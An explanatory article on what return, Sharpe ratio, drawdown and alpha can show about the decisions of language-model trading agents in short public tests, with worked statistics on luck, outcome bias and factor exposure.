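# What return, Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown can and cannot show about a trading agent's decisions over a short test

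## How trading agents are tested and scored

A trading agent is a program that repeatedly observes a market and places orders without human approval. Since about 2022, researchers and startups have built such agents around large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads prices, and sometimes news, and replies with a trade, which other software sends to an exchange or enters in a simulated account. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to September 2026, counts 80 systems that produce tradable actions and that their developers have put through some form of market test.

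Short tests usually score a trading agent on three numbers. The return is the percentage change in the account's value. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by volatility, a measure of how much the returns vary. The maximum drawdown is the account's largest percentage fall from an earlier peak. Most published tests last under a year, and the public contests last only weeks, yet people treat their rankings as evidence of how well each agent decides. The strength of that evidence depends on how much chance can affect each number in so little time, and on how much of an agent's conduct the three numbers measure.

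### From a decision to a return

Every trading agent works in a loop. It observes, decides and sends an order. The exchange fills the order, and the account's new value becomes part of the next observation. Nof1 is a startup that runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade real money. One trade from its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* illustrates this loop.

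On the morning of 19 October 2025, Nof1's software sent Claude, Anthropic's model, a prompt with recent prices and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies and the state of its account, then worth $10,258.87. Claude replied with an order to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20-fold leverage, which means putting up one twentieth of the position's value as collateral. Its exit plan was to sell at $111,000 to take the profit or at $106,361 to limit the loss. The prompt had shown bitcoin at $107,982.50, and the exchange carried out the order at $108,026, a difference of about $27 on the whole position. The software then called the model every two or three minutes, and Claude kept the position 443 times in a row. Nearly 16 hours after the purchase, the price crossed the target and the position closed automatically.

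The account stood at $12,295.93 at the last call before the exit. Bitcoin had risen 2.6% since the purchase, but the position was about six and a half times the size of the account, so this trade had added $1,755.53, or 17% of the account's earlier value. Smaller gains on two other coins made up most of the rest of the gain.

To score an agent, the testers record the account value at regular moments, usually once a day: cash plus the current worth of all positions. If v<sub>t</sub> is the value on day t, the return for that day is

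r<sub>t</sub> = (v<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>t−1</sub>) / v<sub>t−1</sub>.

A series of returns is always one shorter than the series of account values it is calculated from. An account that goes from $10,000 to $10,100 and then to $9,999 has three values and two returns, +1% and −1%. Yu, Li and You (2025) ran *LiveTradeBench* for 50 trading days, so they divide by 49 to find the share of days on which an agent made money.

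All three scores are calculated from this one series. Claude's stated reasons, its exit plan, its confidence (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the trades it considered but did not make affect the series only through their effect on the account.

### Terms for describing a test

The *evaluation window* is the period over which testers score the agent. The *market path* is the sequence of prices that occurs during the window, one of many that could have occurred. A *run* is one agent's complete pass through one window. Language models generally pick their words with some randomness, so the same agent can make different trades in two runs on the same path. Nof1 saw the rankings of its models change from run to run.

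A *backtest* replays past market data, while a *live test* uses prices as they arrive. Backtests are quick and cheap, but they are poorly suited to language models. ThinkAdvisor (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, whose training data already include what happened that month. One safeguard is to use a test period strictly later than any data the developers used to build or tune the system. Xia and colleagues found such a time-consistent split in 50 of their 80 systems, and explicit transaction costs in only 47. Live tests keep future data out of the model's training, but they take as long as the period they cover.

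Many developers run live tests by streaming real prices into a simulated account, which leaves out part of what happens between placing an order and having it filled. Yu and colleagues, for instance, assume that their agents' trades are too small to move prices, and they do not model how orders are executed. Nof1 chose to trade with real money because simulated trading cannot reproduce every difficulty of getting an order filled.

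Testers compare the agent's return with that of a *benchmark portfolio*, a simple alternative such as buying the same assets on the first day and holding them until the last. Without this comparison, a 5% gain could mean that the agent chose well or that everything it could buy went up.

*Volatility* is the standard deviation of the returns, or roughly how far a typical day's return lies from the average day's. Testers usually state it per year, which for stocks means multiplying the daily figure by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. The *standard error*, which is easily confused with volatility, is how far an estimate, such as an average return, typically lies from the true value because the data are limited. Testing over four times as many independent days halves the standard error of the average return but does not make the account less volatile.

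### Four public tests

According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle has tracked 11 contests in which AI models trade or bet on markets. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The four tests below differ in almost every design choice.

| Test | Window | Agents | Assets | Starting capital | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | 6 models | Futures on six cryptocurrencies | $10,000 each, real money | Profit, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown |
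| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 20 November to 3 December 2025 | 8 models in 4 contests | Tokens that track US technology stocks | $10,000 per model and contest, real money | Profit, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown |
| LiveTradeBench | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 21 models | 15 US stocks and cash; separately, 10 prediction markets | Simulated | Return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown, volatility, win rate |
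| Agent Market Arena | 1 August to 30 September 2025 | 4 agent designs, each with 5 models | Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin, ether | Simulated, equal for all | Return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown, volatility |
| Agentic Trader | Six weeks from April 2026 | 10 models | Currency pairs, the S&P index, precious metals | $100,000 each | Return, account value over time |

In Season 1 of Alpha Arena, all six models received the same prompt and the same numerical data, with no news. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that let a trader bet with leverage on a rising price (going long) or a falling one (going short). Their instruction was to maximise profit, and each prompt included the model's current Sharpe ratio to discourage reckless bets. The models had no record of their earlier decisions beyond their open positions and exit plans, and they could not add to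 an open position.

Two of the six models made a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from Nof1's founder: $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and between $5,799 and $4,126 for the models of the four US companies. The losing models' figures are uncertain, because sources differ. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of both seasons, agrees on the two winners but puts the losses at 31% for Claude and 63% for GPT-5, and ranks Grok 4 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ForkLog ranks Gemini higher. Ross (2025) recalls in *Zero alpha* that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money around 27 October, before falling back to these final balances. Sina also notes that the season had no bitcoin benchmark, and Nof1 warned against using a single run to name a best trading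 model.

Season 1.5 moved to stocks and split the money across four parallel contests: one with the ordinary rules, one with strict limits on losses, one in which each model could see its rivals' balances and ranks, and one that allowed the highest leverage. It ended on 3 December, according to Climateer Investing (2025). Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the total capital. Only xAI's Grok 4.20 made money across the four contests combined, returning 12.11%. Its best single result was a 34.59% return in the contest with visible rivals. If the combined figure pools four accounts of $10,000, that contest supplied about $3,460 of a total profit of roughly $4,840. In that contest, Grok placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt. By late November 2026, Nof1 had not begun Season 2.

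**LiveTradeBench.** Yu and colleagues at the University of Illinois have their agents decide how to divide the whole account rather than choose single trades. The agent sees its holdings, current prices and summaries of recent news, and answers with percentages that add up to 100, such as 50% Nvidia, 35% Walmart and 15% cash. The software then makes the trades needed to reach that division. The agent cannot go short or borrow.

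All 21 agents made money trading stocks, with returns from +1.78% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to +6.25% for GPT-4.1. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64, and no drawdown exceeded 3.54%. Market conditions were probably favorable, since no agent lost money, but the results table has no benchmark portfolio to check this against. The same models also traded on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. Only four of the 21 made money there, and returns ranged from +20.54% to −57.62%. GPT-4.1, which had the highest return in stocks, lost 33.69%. Across all the models, Sharpe ratios in the two markets had almost no correlation.

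**Agent Market Arena.** In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the influence of an agent's language model from that of the software around it. They ran each of four agent designs with five language models. The designs included a single agent with a memory and a team of role-playing analysts who debate before a trader decides. Once a day, the agent chose to buy, sell or hold one asset. A buy earned the asset's percentage change over the day, a sell earned the opposite, and a hold earned nothing.

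This test does include a benchmark portfolio. The best agent on Tesla, the single agent with GPT-4.1, returned 40.83% in two months, while buying Tesla's shares on the first day and holding them returned 46.88%. The agent had a higher Sharpe ratio than the benchmark (6.47 against 6.00) and a smaller maximum drawdown (4.38% against 6.34%). The same agent lost 3.34% on bitcoin, which gained 0.66% over the test. Another design, a simulated hedge fund, lost 29.15% on Tesla and made 39.66% on ether, with identical figures for all five models. Qian and colleagues conclude that language-model agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding, but no agent in their test matched the benchmark's return on Tesla.

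**Agentic Trader.** The University of Hong Kong's business school connected ten models to live currency data and gave them the same tools and leverage settings, but did not prescribe a strategy. *Testing AI in the Real World*, the school's account of the test, reports six-week returns ranging from +9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, with GPT and Zhipu AI's GLM close to break-even. However, a passage on risk in the same text credits Kimi K2.5 with the strongest return. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, Grok about 200, and Qwen between 500 and 800, so profit did not rise with the number of trades. The school calls the outcome a snapshot under one set of market conditions.

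### A worked case

These tests differ in leverage, costs, assets and length, so it is hard to isolate the effect of chance on any one of them. An invented test with round numbers makes the calculation easier.

Suppose an agent trades two assets for 30 trading days, or six weeks. Its daily returns average 0.20%, with a standard deviation of 2%. Without compounding, they add up to 6%. The maximum drawdown is 9%, and cash earns nothing.

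Either of two agents could have produced this record of 30 returns, and the tester does not know which one did. One is unskilled, with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0, so its average return over an unlimited number of such days would equal that of cash. The other is skilled, with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, so in an average year its return exceeds that of cash by one standard deviation of its yearly returns.

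## Decision quality and how it differs from results

An agent can gain 6% in six weeks by deciding well or by being lucky. To tell these apart, a tester needs a standard for judging decisions that does not depend on their results. Decision analysis, which Ronald Howard helped to found at Stanford University in the 1960s, provides one. According to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four colleagues, Howard coined the field's name after being asked at a General Electric seminar whether the theory he was teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste.

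Walls (2016) calls a decision good if it follows logically from the decision maker's alternatives, information and values. For a trading agent, the alternatives are all the orders it could place, including none. The information is its prompt, anything its tools could look up, and what the model learned in training. The values are the aims its owner set, such as the highest profit within a limit on losses. Decision quality is therefore how good a choice was given what the agent could know when it chose, regardless of the result.

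The definition covers what the agent could have known as well as what it knew. If a single tool call would have revealed that a company was about to report its earnings, an agent that never made the call decided badly. The models in Season 1 of Alpha Arena received no news, so a tester cannot fault them for missing a headline. Howard also held that a probability describes someone's state of knowledge rather than a frequency in the world. Two agents with different information can therefore give the same event different probabilities and both decide well.

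Nothing in this definition depends on later events. So *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, from SDG, a consultancy Howard co-founded, argues that people can know how good a decision is when they make it. Methods for scoring single decisions rely on the same idea.

### Single decisions and the policy behind them

A policy is the rule that determines which action to take in each situation. In a language-model agent, it is the combined effect of the model, the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software. Howard's doctoral work introduced policy iteration, an algorithm that calculates the long-run value of following the current policy, changes the action wherever another would do better, and repeats. Even a good policy can occasionally produce a poor decision, particularly when the model's word choice is partly random, and many of a poor policy's decisions can be sound. Someone choosing an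 agent wants to know about its policy, which will determine all its future trades, but a test shows only a small sample of the policy's decisions.

A single decision has several parts, and each can be good or bad on its own. Claude's purchase of bitcoin on 19 October 2025 had at least four such parts.

- **Forecasting.** Claude bought at $108,026, with a target $2,974 higher and a loss limit $1,665 lower. A price with no tendency to rise or fall would reach the target first about 36% of the time (1,665 divided by 4,639), and the trade would then break even on average before costs. The purchase made sense only if Claude had grounds to put the chance above 36%. The price did reach the target, but it would have done so more than one time in three without any forecasting ability.
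- **Position size.** Reaching the loss limit would have cost about $1,032, or 10% of the account. Whether that is too much depends on the odds. Suppose a trader repeatedly makes a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking 10% of the account each time makes it grow by about 1.5% per bet in the long run. Staking half of it makes the account shrink by about 3.3% per bet, although the forecast is equally good.
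- **Timing.** A trader can be right about the week and still lose by buying just before a dip that triggers the loss limit. Timing also includes the exit. Claude chose 443 times to keep the position, each time with a new price and a different amount left to gain or lose.
- **Keeping to the mandate.** The mandate is the set of rules the owner has laid down, such as which assets the agent may trade and how much it may borrow. An order that suits a contest with high leverage can break the rules of one with strict loss limits, and it remains a bad decision there even if it pays.

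The account's return combines all four. A good forecast can hide a reckless position size, and a lucky exit can hide a bad forecast.

### Good decisions that lose and bad ones that win

Suppose a company has accepted a takeover offer of $50 a share in cash. On the best evidence available, the deal has a 90% chance of closing. If a regulator blocks it, the shares will fall to $35. The expected value of a share is therefore 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $35 = $48.50. One agent buys at $47, while another overlooks the risk of a block and buys at $49. Each invests 5% of its account, which its mandate allows.

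| Decision | Deal closes | Regulator blocks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Good: buy at $47 | Good result: gains $3 a share | Bad result: loses $12 a share |
| Bad: buy at $49 | Good result: gains $1 a share | Bad result: loses $14 a share |

On average, the purchase at $47 gains $1.50 a share and the purchase at $49 loses $0.50. The purchase at $49 still makes money nine times out of ten, so an agent that made similar purchases in ten unrelated deals would have a 35% chance of profiting from every one. A tester who looked only at results would rate the $49 purchase as a good decision whenever the deal closed, and the $47 purchase as a bad one whenever the regulator blocked it.

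The example is easier than real trading because it gives the 90% probability, which the tester would also have to estimate in a real market.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore results when judging a decision, even when they have the probabilities in front of them. Baron and Hershey tested this in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They told participants everything relevant that the decision maker had known and how the decision turned out, and asked them to rate the decision. The result should not have affected the ratings, because it gave no further information about the quality of the choice.

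In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. When asked whether outcomes should count, seven of eight students said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher after success.

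The third experiment is closer to trading. Forty students judged a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated taking the gamble at 7.5 if the man won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the certain $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

Outcomes also affected how much people trusted a decision maker with future choices. In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each red card paid them $20 each. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, which was half red, or a mystery deck of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, since that suggested the mystery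 deck held more red cards, but right if it was black. When the classmate mistakenly switched and won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate rightly switched and lost both, three became more willing and 12 less willing. The others did not change their answers.

These were small groups of students, but a much larger study supports the main result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, using an analysis registered in advance. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could compare the two versions. On the same scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

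However, most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count, so many of them may have meant something different by a good decision. The 44 who clearly thought that outcomes should not count still gave higher average ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which the results of risky investments changed people's trust in financial agents, even when chance alone had determined those results.

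Better information about a decision seems to reduce outcome bias in how people judge it. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports an investment experiment in which advice that removed doubt about a decision's quality could eliminate the bias from people's judgements, especially after bad outcomes. The advice did not stop people from feeling worse about those outcomes.

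### From "it made money" to "it decides well"

Using results is not always a bias. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and that it can teach something about the odds over a series of similar decisions. Testers of trading agents are partly in this position. They can keep every prompt, but they cannot see exactly what a model learned in training or how it weighed the facts. So a profit is some evidence of good decisions. To get from the profit to the conclusion that the agent decides well, though, a tester needs all of these premises:

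1. The profit is real: it remains after fees, at prices the agent could have obtained. Many of the tests that Xia and colleagues surveyed had no explicit transaction costs.
2. The agent's choices produced the profit, and not a rise in everything it could buy. LiveTradeBench's table of stock results has no benchmark portfolio, so it cannot separate the two explanations.
3. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the profit.
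4. The agent took only risks that its owner had accepted. A profit from an oversized bet does not meet this condition.
5. The policy is stable enough for its conduct in the test to be typical. The changes of rank between Nof1's runs are a reason to doubt this.

The worked case makes it possible to calculate how much the profit does to rule out luck. The method is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence:

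odds of skill after the test = odds of skill before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is for a skilled agent than for an unskilled one. In the worked case, the skilled agent has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, so its average daily return is 1/√252, or 0.063, standard deviations. With a daily standard deviation of 2%, that is 0.126% a day, or μ = 3.78% over 30 days. The unskilled agent averages zero. If the days are independent, either agent's 30-day return has a standard deviation of σ = 2% × √30 = 10.95%, so chance typically moves the result almost three times as much as skill does.

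If the returns also follow a bell curve, the skilled agent ends the 30 days with a gain about 64% of the time, and the unskilled agent 50%. A tester who hears only that the agent made money should multiply the odds of skill by about 1.27. The exact result, a gain of 6%, is weaker evidence, because it rules out the large gains that favour skill most. For a return of x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the skilled agent's bell curve at x divided by the height of the unskilled agent's:

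likelihood ratio = exp[(μx − μ²/2) / σ²].

At x = 6% this gives about 1.14. Suppose the tester thought beforehand that the agent had a 10% chance of being skilled, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Multiplying these odds by 1.14 gives about 0.127, or a probability of about 11%.

| 30-day return | Likelihood ratio | Chance of skill, starting from 10% | Chance of skill, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
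| −20% | 0.50 | 5% | 33% |
| −6% | 0.78 | 8% | 44% |
| +6% | 1.14 | 11% | 53% |
| +20% | 1.77 | 16% | 64% |

The 6% gain moves a tester who starts at a 10% probability of skill to 11%, and one who starts at 50% to 53%, which leaves them slightly further apart. A gain of less than about 1.9% would count slightly against skill, because it is closer to the unskilled agent's average than to the skilled agent's. The agent would have to gain about 72% in the 30 days to raise the probability of skill from 10% to 50%. That is more than six standard deviations above either agent's average, so a tester who saw such a gain should first doubt the assumptions about volatility.

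The calculation makes the test look more informative than it would be in practice, because it considers only two possible agents and treats their volatility as known. It also accounts only for luck, so an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 could still break its mandate or owe its returns to a rising market.

### The objection from results

An investor could object that the whole purpose of a trading agent is to make money. The definition of decision quality refers to the owner's aims, and Alpha Arena's instruction was to maximise profit. If an agent seems to reason well but loses money for ten years, its reasoning was not good.

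The objection also concerns who does the grading. To call a trade bad, a reviewer needs to know what the evidence implied at the time, but nobody knows the true probabilities in a market, and the reviewer's forecast may be worse than the agent's. Language models can also write persuasive reasons for almost any trade, and those reasons need not be what produced the order. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. A profit in a real account is much harder to fake than an explanation. Any score for reasoning would also have to be validated by showing that agents with higher scores go on to make more money.

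The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* holds that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. A policy that keeps losing after a fair number of trials is a bad policy for an owner who wants profit, even if its explanations sound good.

But this is a claim about averages, and a short test supplies a single draw. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses the example of poker, in which experienced players stick with a choice that wins 51% of the time even though it will often lose. They call judging a play by one hand "resulting", and they do not mean it kindly. If each hand wins or loses the same amount, a player with a 51% chance is ahead after one hand 51% of the time, and after 10,000 hands about 98% of the time. (The equal amounts are essential. The bad purchase in the takeover example wins 90% of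 the time and still loses money on average.)

The Bayesian calculation already uses all 30 daily results from the 30-day test. When the volatility is known and the days are independent, the total return contains all the information those days provide about the agent's true average return. A longer test does help. The skilled agent is ahead 84% of the time after one year and 98% of the time after four, while the unskilled agent stays at 50%.

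Few trading agents stay unchanged for four years, so an owner who waits that long for enough results to settle the question will probably learn about a model that nobody uses any more. For example, Season 1 of Alpha Arena included Grok 4, but the overall winner of Season 1.5, which began 17 days after Season 1 ended, was a newer model, Grok 4.20.

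## Return

Few owners can wait years to judge an agent, so most start with its return over one short period. Testers calculate that return in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same 30 days.

### Simple, logarithmic and annualised returns

Percentage changes in the account's value are called simple returns. To get the cumulative return R over n days, the tester multiplies the daily growth factors:

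R = (1 + r<sub>1</sub>)(1 + r<sub>2</sub>) … (1 + r<sub>n</sub>) − 1.

Adding up the daily returns only approximates the total return, and the approximation is poor when the moves are large. A gain of 100% and a loss of 48% add up to 52%, but an account that goes through both ends up only 4% ahead. DeepSeek's account did roughly this in Season 1 of Alpha Arena. In the worked case, the 30 daily returns add up to 6% and compound to about 5.5%. That difference is small compared with the effect of chance, so 6% is accurate enough for what follows.

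The logarithmic return for a day is ln(v<sub>t</sub> / v<sub>t−1</sub>). Logarithmic returns add up exactly over time, which makes them convenient for statistics. They are close to simple returns for small moves (a 1% rise is a logarithmic return of 0.995%) but not for large ones (a 50% loss is a logarithmic return of −69.3%). Simple returns are convenient for portfolios, because a portfolio's simple return is the weighted average of its assets' simple returns.

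An annualised return is the return the agent would make in a year if it kept growing at the same rate:

annualised return = (1 + R)<sup>252/n</sup> − 1.

A trading year contains 8.4 windows of 30 trading days, so a 30-day gain of 6% annualises to 1.06<sup>8.4</sup> − 1, or 63%, and a loss of 6% annualises to a loss of 41%. Annualising adds no information and magnifies the error. In the worked case, chance typically moves the 30-day return by 10.95 percentage points. A return that far below 6% is a loss of about 5%, which annualises to −35%, and a return that far above 6% is a gain of about 17%, which annualises to +273%.

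Investment firms that claim to follow CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards for Firms* (2019) must not annualise returns for periods of less than a year, and most tests of trading agents are shorter than that.

### Return relative to a benchmark portfolio

Testers compare an agent with its benchmark portfolio by subtracting one return from the other or by dividing one final value by the other. In Agent Market Arena, the best agent on Tesla returned 40.83%, while buying and holding returned 46.88%. The agent's return was 6.05 percentage points lower, and its final value was 4.1% lower.

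The choice of benchmark usually matters more than the arithmetic. CFA Institute requires one that reflects the strategy and includes dividends, since an index that leaves them out is easier to beat. Even so, an agent can beat one reasonable benchmark and trail another. In a test on 2020 prices in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and 40.1% for an equal split of the 56 stocks the agent could choose from. Wang had drawn up that list from today's largest companies, which tend to have done well since 2020.

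### What a return establishes

A correctly calculated return shows how much the account gained or lost over the test period, after any costs the tester deducted. It is a fact about the past and requires no assumptions about probability. It does not show whether the agent could have obtained those prices with real money, what risks it took, or which part of the system produced the gain.

A system's return does not show which of its parts produced the gain. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the wider economy, with a rule that buys stocks that have recently risen. Its simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The language models contributed nothing to this gain, because the account ran on fixed fallback rules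 throughout, but a reader who knew only the design and the return could easily have credited them.

A return also depends on how the tester simulates trading. When Jia and colleagues reconstructed the same system's strategy from historical prices, the return was 25.8 points higher than the account's over the same dates, partly because the account had a period without trades and still held remnants of old positions.

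### Exposure and alpha

Part of an agent's return comes from its exposures, meaning how strongly its account moves with the market or with a style such as growth stocks. To separate this part from the rest, testers use a regression, which finds the combination of market and style returns that best fits the agent's daily returns:

r<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub> = α + β(m<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) + s<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1,t</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2,t</sub> + … + e<sub>t</sub>.

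Here c<sub>t</sub> is the return on cash on day t, m<sub>t</sub> is the market's return and each f is the return of a style, such as small companies' return minus large companies' return. The fit gives beta (β), the style exposures (s) and alpha (α), the average daily return that the exposures don't explain. The remainder, e<sub>t</sub>, averages zero. Jensen (1967) introduced this use of alpha in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964* to estimate how much the forecasting ability of 115 fund managers had added to their returns.

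Suppose the market falls by 5% over five days, and cash earns nothing. One agent keeps half its account in an index fund and half in cash. A second agent also keeps half in cash but buys stocks that lose an extra 0.1% of the account every day.

| Day | Market | Half in an index fund | Half in worse stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.6% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| 3 | −2.0% | −1.0% | −1.1% |
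| 4 | +2.0% | +1.0% | +0.9% |
| 5 | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.6% |
| Sum | −5.0% | −2.5% | −3.0% |
| Beta | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alpha per day | 0 | 0 | −0.1% |

Both agents beat the market, the first by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 2. The first did so only because it held cash, and the second despite choosing its stocks badly. Both would have underperformed a rising market if they had traded the same way.

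Real returns do not fit the line this neatly, so alpha has a standard error. Suppose the exposures explained two-thirds of the variance of the daily returns in the worked case. The standard error of alpha would then be about 0.21% a day, or 53% a year. An estimate is conventionally called statistically significant when its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2 or below about −2. Chance alone produces a value that far from zero about 5% of the time. To reach significance, the agent would need an alpha of about 0.42% a day, more than twice its average return.

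### A regression on 91 runs

Wang applied this method to six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models traded the 56 stocks in three periods: a rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and made its trading decisions after every fifth trading day. It could hold up to ten stocks, could not go short, paid trading costs, and earned interest on spare cash. In about half of the runs, Wang disguised the names and dates to limit what the models could remember. The table gives results for the disguised runs, averaging each model's return across them.

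| Period | S&P 500 fund | Equal split of the 56 stocks | Trend-following rule | The six models | Models' average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | +11.4% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +40.1% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

Every model beat the market comfortably in 2022, but an account with 44% in the index fund and the rest in cash would have lost only about 8% before interest. The agents also leaned away from growth stocks, which helped them because those stocks fell further than most that year.

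Wang's regression had four factors: the market, company size, growth, and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising). None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. In the median run, exposures to these factors accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts.

A single run without a significant alpha is weak evidence against skill. In a run of about a year, alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would have failed to reach significance about nine times in ten. With that much noise, it would take about 23 years of data for an alpha of 3% a year to reach a t-statistic of 2. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, which makes it unlikely that these agents typically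 had a useful edge in picking stocks.

That conclusion applies to general-purpose models that traded large US companies on public prices and headlines, without tools or a long memory. Specialised systems may do better. *Alpha-R1* (2025) presents a language model trained to screen signals for choosing stocks, and reports alphas of 32% to 60% a year in four groups of Chinese and US stocks, with t-statistics from 2.07 to 3.02. The betas were only 0.12 to 0.24, so a rising market does not explain the result. However, the regression used to estimate these alphas controls only for the market, so some of the alpha could still come from a style such as momentum.

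### Splitting returns by holdings

A tester who knows what the agent held each day can split the return more finely. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Knowing to Doing*, which introduces the KTD-Fin benchmark. Ten models traded stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. They saw only prices and trading volumes, with names and dates disguised.

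For each day, Zhu and colleagues compared all the stocks and estimated three parts of each stock's return: one common to all stocks, one due to nine style traits such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder specific to that stock. They then weighted these parts by the agent's holdings. The weighted remainder is the selection alpha, which shows whether the agent's stocks returned more than others with the same traits. This method accounts for daily changes in exposure, unlike a regression with one fixed beta.

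| Model | Total | Common | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9% | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +18.6% | +38.5% | +23.1% | −43.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% |

Nine of the ten models had a negative selection alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, was barely above zero. All ten gained from the common part and from style. GPT-5.5 came second in the main ranking by return, with 61.3%, but sixth by selection alpha. (The ranking uses the median run and the split uses the average, so their totals differ.)

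The four models with the worst selection alphas also traded the most. Their annual turnover was 73 to 101, compared with 14 to 44 for the other six. Trading costs may explain part of their poor results, because selection alpha is the return left after market and style effects are removed, and those costs reduce it. Those trades would still have left an owner worse off.

### Whether choosing the exposure is a skill

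An agent that holds cash in a falling market loses less, which its owner may value. Subtracting the return from exposure could therefore discard a real ability. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) defines a fund manager's alpha to include gains from market timing, meaning changes in exposure that anticipate the market, on the grounds that a manager who can do this is as attractive as one who picks better assets.

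Timing is different from the average level of exposure. If w<sub>t</sub> is the share of the account in the index fund on day t and w̄ is its average over the window, the return splits into two sums over all days:

Σ w<sub>t</sub>m<sub>t</sub> = w̄ Σ m<sub>t</sub> + Σ (w<sub>t</sub> − w̄)m<sub>t</sub>.

The first term is what a constant share would have earned, and the second is the gain from timing. Suppose that, over the same five days as before, an agent holds 100% in the index fund on day 2, 75% on day 4 and 25% on the other days. Its average share is 50%, the same as that of the agent that always holds half, but it gains 0.5% instead of losing 2.5%, so timing added 3 points. A regression with a single beta would give this agent an alpha of about 0.55% a day. Alpha therefore still includes the gain from good timing, though it excludes the benefit of a constant cash share.

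The right average share in stocks depends partly on the owner's tolerance for losses. That share reflects a forecast only if the agent holds less stock when it has reason to expect a fall. Wang's agents averaged between 44% and 57% in stocks in all three periods, so their large cash share in 2022 looks more like a habit than a prediction. In 2020 their timing was poor. They held an average of 69% in stocks when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it bottomed on 23 March. By the end of June, when the market had largely recovered, they were back to only 42%.

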